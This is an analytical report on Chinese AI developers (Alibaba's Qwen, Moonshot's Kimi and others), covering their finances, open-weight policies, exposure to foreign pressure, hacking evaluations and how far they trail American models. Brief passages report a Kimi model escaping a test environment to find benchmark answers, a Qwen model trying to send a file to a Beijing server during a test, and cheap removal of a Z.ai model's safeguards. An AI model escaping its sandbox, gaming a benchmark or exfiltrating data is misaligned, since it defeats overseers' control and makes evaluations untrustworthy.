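Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has more ties to the rest of the world than DeepSeek. Its shares trade in New York as well as Hong Kong, it runs shopping sites in Turkey and South-East Asia, and it rents computing power to customers in many countries. Foreign governments therefore have more ways to pressure it. China's refrigerator makers were similarly exposed to foreign pressure in the 1980s, and their need for export markets helped bring China into the ozone treaty.

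### The company behind Qwen

Most of Alibaba's revenue comes from shopping. The Qwen team belongs to a division called AI Labs and Applications, which also makes a consumer app and office software. A separate division sells cloud computing and designs chips. The figures below come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) and, for the later quarter, from Rao's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's November results.

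| Billions of yuan | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Group revenue | 269.0 | 271.5 |
| Cloud and chips: revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| AI labs and apps: revenue | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AI labs and apps: loss | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| Capital spending | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |

The AI division lost 24.4 billion yuan (about $3.6 billion) in six months, roughly half of what DeepSeek raised in its funding round. Alibaba can afford this because its e-commerce business earned 39.7 billion yuan in the June quarter alone. Data centres and chips cost far more than the lab's losses, with capital spending of 118 billion yuan over the two quarters. In August the company sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares to fund more AI investment.

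Alibaba also has its own chip designer, T-Head, whereas DeepSeek relies on Huawei for that work. More than 650 outside customers use T-Head's Zhenwu chips through Alibaba's cloud. In August the cloud division began renting out clusters of them that can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters. A new chip, the V900, is due in early 2027. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, expects the growing supply of these chips to help the company stop burning cash in the second half of 2028. Alibaba says the chips can train models as well as run them, but it is unclear how much of Qwen's training has used them.

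### Free models and their American users

Qwen spread abroad largely through open-weight models. Some of the best information about who uses them comes from two critics, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees. On 20 November 2026, they published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that Chinese models of all kinds made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

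Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). DoorDash, a food-delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one.

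The chairs see a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment spread through rural America because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) argue that AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also accuse major Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect answers from American models, then copying those models' abilities by training on the answers, a technique called distillation.

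Their twelve recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. The federal ban would allow narrow waivers. The chairs also want an American programme to build open-weight models, and ingredient lists for AI products so that buyers can see which models they contain. Washington had been considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models since at least July, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

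DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison with Huawei. The company said it could take up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working even if its developer changes the terms or Beijing cuts off access to later versions. The chairs' argument about tracing is stronger. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified it.

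Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere gave the committees documents and briefings, but none immediately answered a request for comment for Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The accounts by Smalley, IANS and Bot Mutiny include no reply from Alibaba either. The closest thing to a Chinese response was *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published in August after the committees wrote to DoorDash. It cited industry experts who called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

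### Why Alibaba closed its best model

Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, four days before the House report came out, and did not release its weights. Only one earlier model in the Max line had open weights. That was Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the launch with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba was returning to its usual practice of keeping Max weights closed after an exception of about three months.

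| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 3 August 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Weights | Open | Closed |
| Total parameters | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 95 billion | 71 billion |
| Average cost per task in Alibaba's own test | $4.43 | $1.67 |

Alibaba still plans to release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models openly, in stages, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

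Giving models away can make commercial sense for a company that sells computing. Developers who build a product on a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's servers to run it, or pay for a stronger version. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) says the company sees large opportunities outside China in selling computing and access to its models. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026) reports that Alibaba's shares rose 7 percent in Hong Kong after the release of Qwen3.8-Max, although investors may have cared more about the model's performance than about its open weights.

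The House chairs put more weight on state policy. They point out that China's State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy described cheap exports as a way to create lasting dependence. The commercial and political explanations are compatible, but if the state's wishes had been decisive, it would be odd for Alibaba to close its best model while the policy was in force. The chairs also note reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, so official policy may be changing.

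Free models have a commercial drawback for Alibaba, because Airbnb can run its customer service on Qwen without paying Alibaba anything. The drawback is greater for a very large model. Even at 4 bits per parameter, 2.4 trillion parameters fill 1.2 terabytes of memory, more than most companies would want to manage themselves. They would rather rent the model from a cloud company, and if the weights are open, that company could be one of Alibaba's competitors. Anyone who wants Qwen4-Max has to use Alibaba's own services, which fits Wu's goal of more than $100 billion in revenue from outside cloud customers by 2030.

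This explanation is an inference, since Alibaba's launch announcement did not mention releasing the Max weights or explain why it was withholding them. Safety is another possible reason. Alibaba said it had removed training data meant to make the model better at cyberattacks, while keeping data on finding and fixing software flaws. It also added training to reduce chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Such precautions last longer in a closed model. The House report estimates that stripping the safeguards from an open model made by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) cost about $4,400 and reduced its refusals of harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

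Whatever Alibaba's reason for closing Qwen4-Max, a closed flagship would make common limits easier to apply. If governments agreed to restrict models of a certain ability, Alibaba could withdraw Qwen4-Max or change it for every customer at once, whereas it cannot recall Qwen3.8-Max, which it released openly. But Alibaba switched from an open flagship to a closed one within four months, and it could change its mind again, especially if a competitor's open model started taking its customers.

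### What foreign governments could withhold

Foreign sales are a fairly small part of Alibaba's business. International e-commerce brought in 27.8 billion yuan in the June quarter, about 10 percent of group revenue. Adding the wholesale business would raise the share to about 15 percent, but that business also serves buyers inside China. The profits at stake are probably smaller still, since Alibaba thought it worth announcing that AliExpress, one of its main foreign shopping sites, had made an operating profit. Foreign sales could be higher than these figures suggest, because Alibaba's breakdown of revenue by division does not separate foreign cloud customers from Chinese ones.

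A ban on open Qwen models would cost Alibaba little directly, because users like Airbnb pay it nothing. But Qwen4-Max is closed, and foreign customers have to buy access from Alibaba, so foreign governments now have sales they could block. Those sales are currently probably small compared with Alibaba's shopping revenue.

The New York listing gives American regulators some influence as well. Alibaba must file annual reports with them, and they could in principle force its shares off the exchange. But its shares also trade in Hong Kong, it has just shown that it can raise $10 billion in Hong Kong dollars, and at the end of June it held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments. A delisting would also hurt American shareholders. Foreign investors could not easily push the company towards common limits themselves, because a group of senior managers, the Alibaba Partnership, has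 special rights to nominate directors.

Restrictions on chips and computing seem to affect Alibaba most. Wu told investors in November that governments in several regions were changing their rules on computing power, and that Alibaba might scale back its long-term plans for data centres at home and abroad. Rao reports that, partly because of new export rules, Wu set a target of 30 to 45 percent growth in cloud revenue for the next year, down from 53 percent in the latest quarter. At the cloud division's current size, the difference between 30 and 45 percent is about 9 billion yuan a quarter, a third of international e-commerce revenue.

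Wu's remarks suggest that foreign rules can change Alibaba's investment plans. The company had little to gain by inventing a threat to its fastest-growing large business, although a chief executive has reasons to prepare investors for slower growth and blame governments for it. But Alibaba, like DeepSeek, cannot escape the rules by accepting limits on its models, and T-Head's chips should make the rules matter less over time.

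American government lists are another possible source of pressure. Exporters need a licence to sell American technology to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Zhipu is on the list, yet in September 2026 an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could carry out complex hacking tasks about as well as a model that American developers had judged too dangerous to release widely five months earlier. A listing might hurt Alibaba more than Zhipu, because Alibaba does much more business abroad and its foreign customers, suppliers and investors could become wary. The size of that effect is hard to estimate.

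### Alibaba and the refrigerator makers

Chinese refrigerator makers used CFCs but did not need to make them, so they could support the ozone treaty as long as they had a substitute. Much of Alibaba is in a similar position. Its shopping sites need good AI models but could probably do without the world's most capable ones. The Qwen lab is more like a CFC plant, because common limits would restrict what it makes.

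Separate ministries argued for the refrigerator makers and the chemical plants, whereas Alibaba's management can settle differences between its businesses itself. So far it has backed the lab. In their May 2026 letter to shareholders, Wu and the chairman, Joe Tsai, called AI and cloud computing a future "growth engine" and promised to invest in stronger models, but did not mention international limits.

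Another difference is that the ozone treaty's members objected only to the CFCs in Chinese refrigerators, while the House chairs object to Qwen because its developer answers to Beijing. If their recommendations became law, a Qwen model that met every common limit would still need a waiver before federal contractors could use it. Market access gives Alibaba no reason to accept limits if Washington intends to withhold it anyway. Governments that are less worried about Chinese technology could make a more credible offer, but they have fewer chips to sell.

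Alibaba might still benefit from common rules. Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published, so a limit on model capabilities could restrict the leading American companies before it restricted Qwen. It could also reduce what Alibaba spends on competing with them, and common rules would be simpler to follow than different rules in every country. But limits on training or running large models could reduce demand for the computing that Alibaba sells, and its computing business is growing much faster than its shopping business.

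There are some signs that Alibaba responds to foreign concerns about safety, much as refrigerator makers cut their CFC use when European buyers asked for proof. In October, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Alibaba announced the safety changes in Qwen4-Max a few weeks later, according to Stan. The timing does not show that Cohere's statement led to the changes. Buyers also have no way to check what Alibaba removed from its training data, whereas a laboratory could test a refrigerator for CFCs.

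The most useful evidence of Alibaba's interest in common limits would be what it tells Chinese officials in private. Historians know mainly from Zhao's interviews with officials, conducted years afterwards, that the Ministry of Light Industry argued for the ozone treaty on behalf of its exporters. Without a similar record for Alibaba, outsiders can only guess at its interest from its accounts and its choice of which models to release.

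## Moonshot and the many smaller Chinese developers

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in 2023, after studying AI at Carnegie Mellon University. The company has no shopping business to fund its Kimi models, so it depends on investors and paying customers. In October 2026 it tried to make a new model worse at hacking before releasing the weights publicly. Moonshot is therefore a useful test of how far a Chinese developer will limit itself, and of how much one developer's restraint achieves when dozens of others are building similar models.

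### Money, people and chips

Moonshot raised $500 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.3 billion, according to *Kimi*, a page of stories about the company on the Chinese news site DoNews. By May 2026 it had raised a total of 37.6 billion yuan (about $5.6 billion). China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) puts its value in September at $50 billion, nearly twelve times the December figure. Its investors include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, which all build competing models, and China Mobile, a state-owned phone company.

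Moonshot plans to sell shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. The sale still needs official approval, which gives Beijing leverage over the company. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that Moonshot had to unwind its overseas holding structure after Chinese regulators changed their rules.

Foreign customers seem to matter more to Moonshot than to Alibaba. DoNews reported in February 2026 that Moonshot earned more abroad than in China. In June it hired Jin Wenyi, who had led the overseas expansion of the game company miHoYo, to run the Kimi business. By September it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to share revenue if they offered Kimi to their cloud customers. The US government could probably block those deals, so it could withhold more from Moonshot, relative to the company's size, than from Alibaba.

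Zhang Yutong, Moonshot's president, said in January that the company used 1 percent of the resources of the top American labs. This was partly a boast about efficiency, but Moonshot does seem to be short of chips. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 in July because it could not serve them all, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Chen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot wanted more of Nvidia's export-controlled Blackwell chips for a much larger successor to K3.

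Financing documents seen by Bloomberg suggest that Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The servers belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought them from a company that mainly sold alcohol. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the distributor. The White House had already accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned Nvidia chips.

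If the documents are accurate, Moonshot agreed to pay about 4.5 times the American rate for servers that would have cost it about $14 million in the United States. The difference of about $50 million is a rough estimate of what legal access to chips might be worth to the company. Access would be worth far more on a larger order. Servers like these usually hold eight chips each, so this order was probably for 256 chips, while DeepSeek used 2,048 weaker chips to train V3.

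### Kimi K3 and its independent tests

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, but uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that K3's design turns computing into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's did, but reports that K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

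Moonshot found a way to charge some companies for using a model that anyone can download. K2's licence only required large commercial users to display the model's name, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. K3's licence adds commercial obligations for companies that sell access to the model as a service, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Alibaba may have closed its flagship partly because other cloud companies could rent out an open one. A licence like K3's addresses that problem while keeping the model open, since Microsoft and Amazon can be expected to honour contracts. The licence would not deter a criminal who downloads the model. The model's size may be more of an obstacle, because Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips.

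British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking ability and published the results four days before the weights came out. CAISI (2026), the American institute's account, describes two tests:

- On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 percent. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the best open model at hacking, scored 24 percent. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41.
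- In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average. GLM-5.2 managed 11 and the leading American models 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The security company Irregular similarly found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) that K3 had caught up on some long tasks, but that the strongest closed models were more reliable on the hardest ones.

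Moonshot warned that K3 was prone to "excessive proactiveness" and might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the model escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online.

### Removing cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and released it as open weights in November. The model is K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company added a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks but kept general programming. It also trained a similar version with the cyberattack material left in, then compared the two on its own test of finding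 and exploiting software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the new training had added 57.2 points to K3's score, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. This is not very surprising, because a model that can read code well enough to repair it can often work out how to break it without being trained in hacking. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, and leaving material out of the later training would not erase what K3 had already learned.

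Moonshot could perhaps have gone further by also cutting back on programming ability, but that is one of the main things it sells. It advertised that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a coding test, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. The company gave up some ability that few paying customers would miss, which is probably the most we should expect from a business acting alone.

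The British institute AISI then tested the released model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open-weight model had reached that level before. K3.1 Pro did not refuse the work. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

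Whether Moonshot kept its promise depends on how we read it. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot kept the promise, because Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger ones. But AISI's result suggests that Moonshot did extend the hacking ability anyone can download, which matters more to people defending a hospital or a power company. The promise also has no fixed ceiling, because whenever an American company produces a better hacking model, Moonshot can release a better open one without breaking it.

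The cuts may not have been entirely voluntary either. A week before the launch, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware, and restrictions on AI tools that search for software flaws. Moonshot also needed Chinese approval for its share sale and was under pressure from Washington. *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, presented the limit on cyberattacks as one of the model's features. If official pressure contributed to the cuts, that is encouraging for common limits, because it means governments can influence what Moonshot releases.

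### Other companies' promises

Chinese developers have made broader promises too. In May 2024 Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to publish the levels of risk at which they would hold a model back. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. These commitments covered testing models and protecting them from attack.

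Neither document created inspections or penalties, so outsiders have to judge mainly by the models. Z.ai's record is not reassuring, because the House report says someone could cheaply strip the safeguards from one of its open models. That does not prove Z.ai broke a promise, since a company can test a model carefully, find that it is risky and still decide the risk is acceptable.

Moonshot has at least begun to publish more. Its launch post for K3 gave scores for coding, office work and image understanding, but none for hacking. For K3.1 Pro, it published the unflattering comparison above, including the 81 percent figure. Outsiders could not have calculated the effect of the cuts because they do not have the version without them.

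ByteDance held back a product for a different reason. According to Gul, it paused the worldwide launch of its video generator, Seedance, after Hollywood studios threatened to sue. The studios could take a specific complaint to court, but nobody can sue Z.ai for setting its risk threshold too high.

### A changing group of leaders

The wider industry includes start-ups, listed technology companies and firms whose main business has little to do with AI.

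| Developer | Owner | Funding | Release policy | Recent model (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Founder and investors | Valued at $50 billion | Open weights, with conditions for cloud companies | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) |
| DeepSeek | Founder and investors | Valued at about $74 billion | Open weights | V4.1-Flash (September) |
| Z.ai | Public shareholders | Market value of $66 billion | Open weights | GLM-5.2 (by June) |
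| Alibaba | Public shareholders | Profits from shopping; $10 billion share sale | Smaller models open, flagship closed | Qwen4-Max (November) |
| Meituan | Public shareholders | Food-delivery business | Available through OpenRouter | LongCat 2.0 (June) |
| ByteDance | Private company | TikTok and other apps | Worldwide launch of Seedance paused | Seedance (video) |

Tencent, MiniMax and StepFun also maintain their own models. Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) reports that in October DeepSeek was raising 80 to 100 billion yuan in a round led by Tencent and CATL.

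The leading Chinese developer has changed several times since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Moonshot was still fairly obscure later that year. According to an earlier CAISI evaluation, its K2 Thinking model had only a tenth as many downloads one month after release as R1 had at the same age. In February 2026, Chinese models overtook American ones in use on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, and DoNews credits MiniMax's M2.5 and Moonshot's K2.5 with leading the rise. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 reached OpenRouter's top three in June, the month it came out. Xiaomi's MiMo models first appeared in 2025 and accounted for nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic within a year.

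Z.ai had the best open model for hacking in June, and K3 overtook it in July. *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that newer models from Z.ai and DeepSeek had moved up the leaderboards again by October. Some of these rankings measure popularity, which depends on price as well as ability, so they do not reliably show which models are best. Investors have changed their minds about as often. In June, Z.ai was worth $80 billion and Moonshot was seeking a $30 billion valuation, according to Dina's *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (2026). By September, Z.ai had lost $14 billion in value and Moonshot had gained $20 billion.

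### Why the number of developers matters

Gul considers China's many developers a strength because the country would stay near the frontier even if one or two of them failed. For the same reason, restraining one or two would achieve little. On Moonshot's hacking test, the company cut K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, but DeepSeek's open model scored 85.7 percent, so the best open model in the comparison was only 4.8 points worse than if Moonshot had cut nothing. Once K3.1 Pro fell below DeepSeek's score, further cuts made no difference to an attacker who could choose between the two.

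A larger group is also less likely to have every member keep to a limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer has a 90 percent chance of keeping to it and decides independently. The chance that all of them do is 0.9³, or 73 percent, for three developers and 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, for twenty.

In practice, a company has more reason to keep to a limit if it expects its competitors to do the same, and less if it sees one of them break it. A government can change everyone's expectations at once by making the limit compulsory. Shared investors such as Tencent might help a little, but Tencent cannot outvote DeepSeek's founder.

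Beijing closed all 37 of China's CFC producers, as well as its halon plants, so a few dozen AI developers are not obviously too many to regulate. Its quotas covered every legal producer, and a limit on AI would likewise have to cover every capable developer from the start, including companies that nobody yet thinks of as AI developers. Xiaomi's rise suggests that a phone maker with enough chips and engineers can join the leading group within about a year. If Liang is right that only three or four Chinese developers will survive, regulating them will get easier, though regulators would still have to watch for new ones.

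The comparison with the foam makers who went back to CFC-11 may be more worrying, because people who download K3.1 Pro would be just as hard to monitor. These users can train the model on the hacking material that Moonshot left out, with far less computing than Moonshot needed to build it. A rule that applied only to developers would not cover them.

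## How far Chinese models trail American ones

In 2026, some published estimates put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind the best American ones, while others put them as much as nine months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from the units, because the same two models can be both 3 percent and five months apart. Most of the rest comes from the choice of tests. On the broadest index, the best Chinese models of summer 2026 were roughly four to eight months behind the best American models on general sale.

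### Why a small percentage can be a long delay

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the gap between Chinese and American models at 15 percent early in the year and 9 percent in May. It fell to 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September. Stanford University's AI Index had already put it at 2.7 percent in March.

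A percentage gap depends on where a scale puts zero, so these figures don't establish that the models are nearly equal. Epoch AI, a research group, merges many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose zero point is arbitrary. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, 3.2 percent below the 162.5 scored by Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship from June. If Epoch had set every score 100 points lower, the gap would be 8.3 percent.

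The share of questions a model gets right has a real zero, but the gap between two models' shares depends on how hard the questions are. CAISI (2026), the US government institute that also tested K3, accounts for this with a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference between the two scores determines the model's chance of success. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. The table applies this ratio to three invented tests.

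| Test | V4 Pro solves | GPT-5.5 would solve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 99.8% | 2.8 points |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Hard | 10% | 61% | 51 points |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. An average that includes many easy tests therefore makes the gap look small. In CAISI's real results, V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a school mathematics contest, and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

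### How the choice of tests changes the answer

Estimates in months avoid the problem of the missing zero, but they still depend on which tests are used. V4 Pro, released in April 2026, got four quite different results.

| Tests | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Those DeepSeek chose to report | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
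| CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5 | 8.5 months |

Artificial Analysis is a testing company that combines benchmarks much as Epoch does. The second row comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which looks for the earliest closed model with the same score. That may understate the lag, because several other American models had already scored higher on Epoch's index before Sonnet 4.6 came out.

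Developers report tests that suit them. Questions from public tests can also end up in a model's training data and raise its score. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public tests but eight to ten on the private ones. PortBench is private, which may partly explain why V4 Pro did badly on it.

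CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its set of tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. V4 Pro also scores just below GPT-5 on Epoch's index, which makes a lag of eight months more believable than one of two months.

The lag also varies with the kind of work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that overall, this June 2026 model matched an American model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. At hacking, it matched one from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

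The most dramatic estimates followed the launch of Kimi K3 in July. Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, at 40 percent lower cost. Epoch's scores for those two models are almost equal, and Opus 4.8 had come out seven weeks earlier, so "weeks" is correct for that pair. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed the same level in March, and Fable 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship. Even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

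### Converting index points into months

The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In mid-July, K3 was 6.1 points below the trend line of 163.4, which is a lag of 5.2 months at that rate. Counting back to the first American model that scored at least as high as K3 gives a lag of 4.4 months.

| Chinese model (2026) | Score | Points below trend | Lag by trend | Time since an American model scored as high |
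|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 152.0 | 10.2 | 8.7 months | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 157.3 | 6.1 | 5.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | 156.4 | 7.6 | 6.5 months | 4.9 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, updated (August) | 155.2 | 9.3 | 8.0 months | 6.2 months |

The trend gives longer lags here partly because the American leaders were slightly below it that summer. None of these figures is precise. Epoch's 90 percent range for K3 is 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of three to seven months by the trend method. Counting back is also sensitive to tiny differences in score. The updated V4 Pro scored 0.1 points more than an American model from December 2025, and with a slightly lower score its lag would have been eight months instead of six.

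The two methods disagree more after a sudden jump. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, six points above the trend. Epoch's table of scores stops in August, before Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max, so the comparison here uses a hypothetical Chinese model released in November and as far below the trend as K3 was. It would score about 162, 12 points behind the leader. At the usual pace, that gap amounts to ten months, but an American model first reached 162 in April, only about seven months earlier.

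when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The first figure estimates how long the follower would need to reach today's leader, and the second how long ago the leaders were where it is now.

Later that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. That forecast is within the range these methods give. The British institute's comparison of K3.1 Pro with an Anthropic model from June suggests a lag of four or five months at hacking.

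Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap has stayed between four and 14 months. Its average lag for open-weight models since January 2026 is four months, the same as a Mozilla estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But comparisons of open with closed models leave out closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max.

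### Models that American companies have not released

Public indices mostly cover models that anyone can use, so they miss those that American companies restrict. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and Epoch's table omits it. CAISI tested it on the same Chrome flaws it later used to test K3. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. Including the restricted model widens the American lead on that test from about 20 points to 36.

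Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so whether the real lag is longer than the public one depends on which side waits longer to release. If American companies held a finished model for three months and Chinese companies for one (invented figures), the real lag would be two months longer than the public one.

### The compute gap

The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its capacity at 7 percent of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $6.4 billion.

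Horinger is 27 months behind the American record, because the largest American site had about the same capacity in August 2024. That record has doubled every seven months since. Epoch expects Horinger to grow far more slowly, reaching the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

For each country as a whole, the United States had 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14 percent, a ratio of about five to one, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, a law and policy website. But American companies concentrate their compute more than Chinese companies do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, about 21 times as much as the Horinger site.

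Huawei's factories are unlikely to close the gap soon, mainly because they are short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

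Chinese models trail American ones by less than the difference in the two countries' compute would suggest. This is partly because most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so national totals exaggerate the difference in compute between leading labs. Chinese companies also rent or smuggle foreign chips. Efficiency and copying explain the rest, though people disagree about how much each contributes.

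### Distillation

A model trained on a competitor's answers can pick up ways of solving problems that the competitor found through expensive experiments.

The amount of text involved can be small. A hypothetical million answers of 5,000 tokens each would total 5 billion tokens, about 0.03 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. They would add little general knowledge but could matter a good deal in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools.

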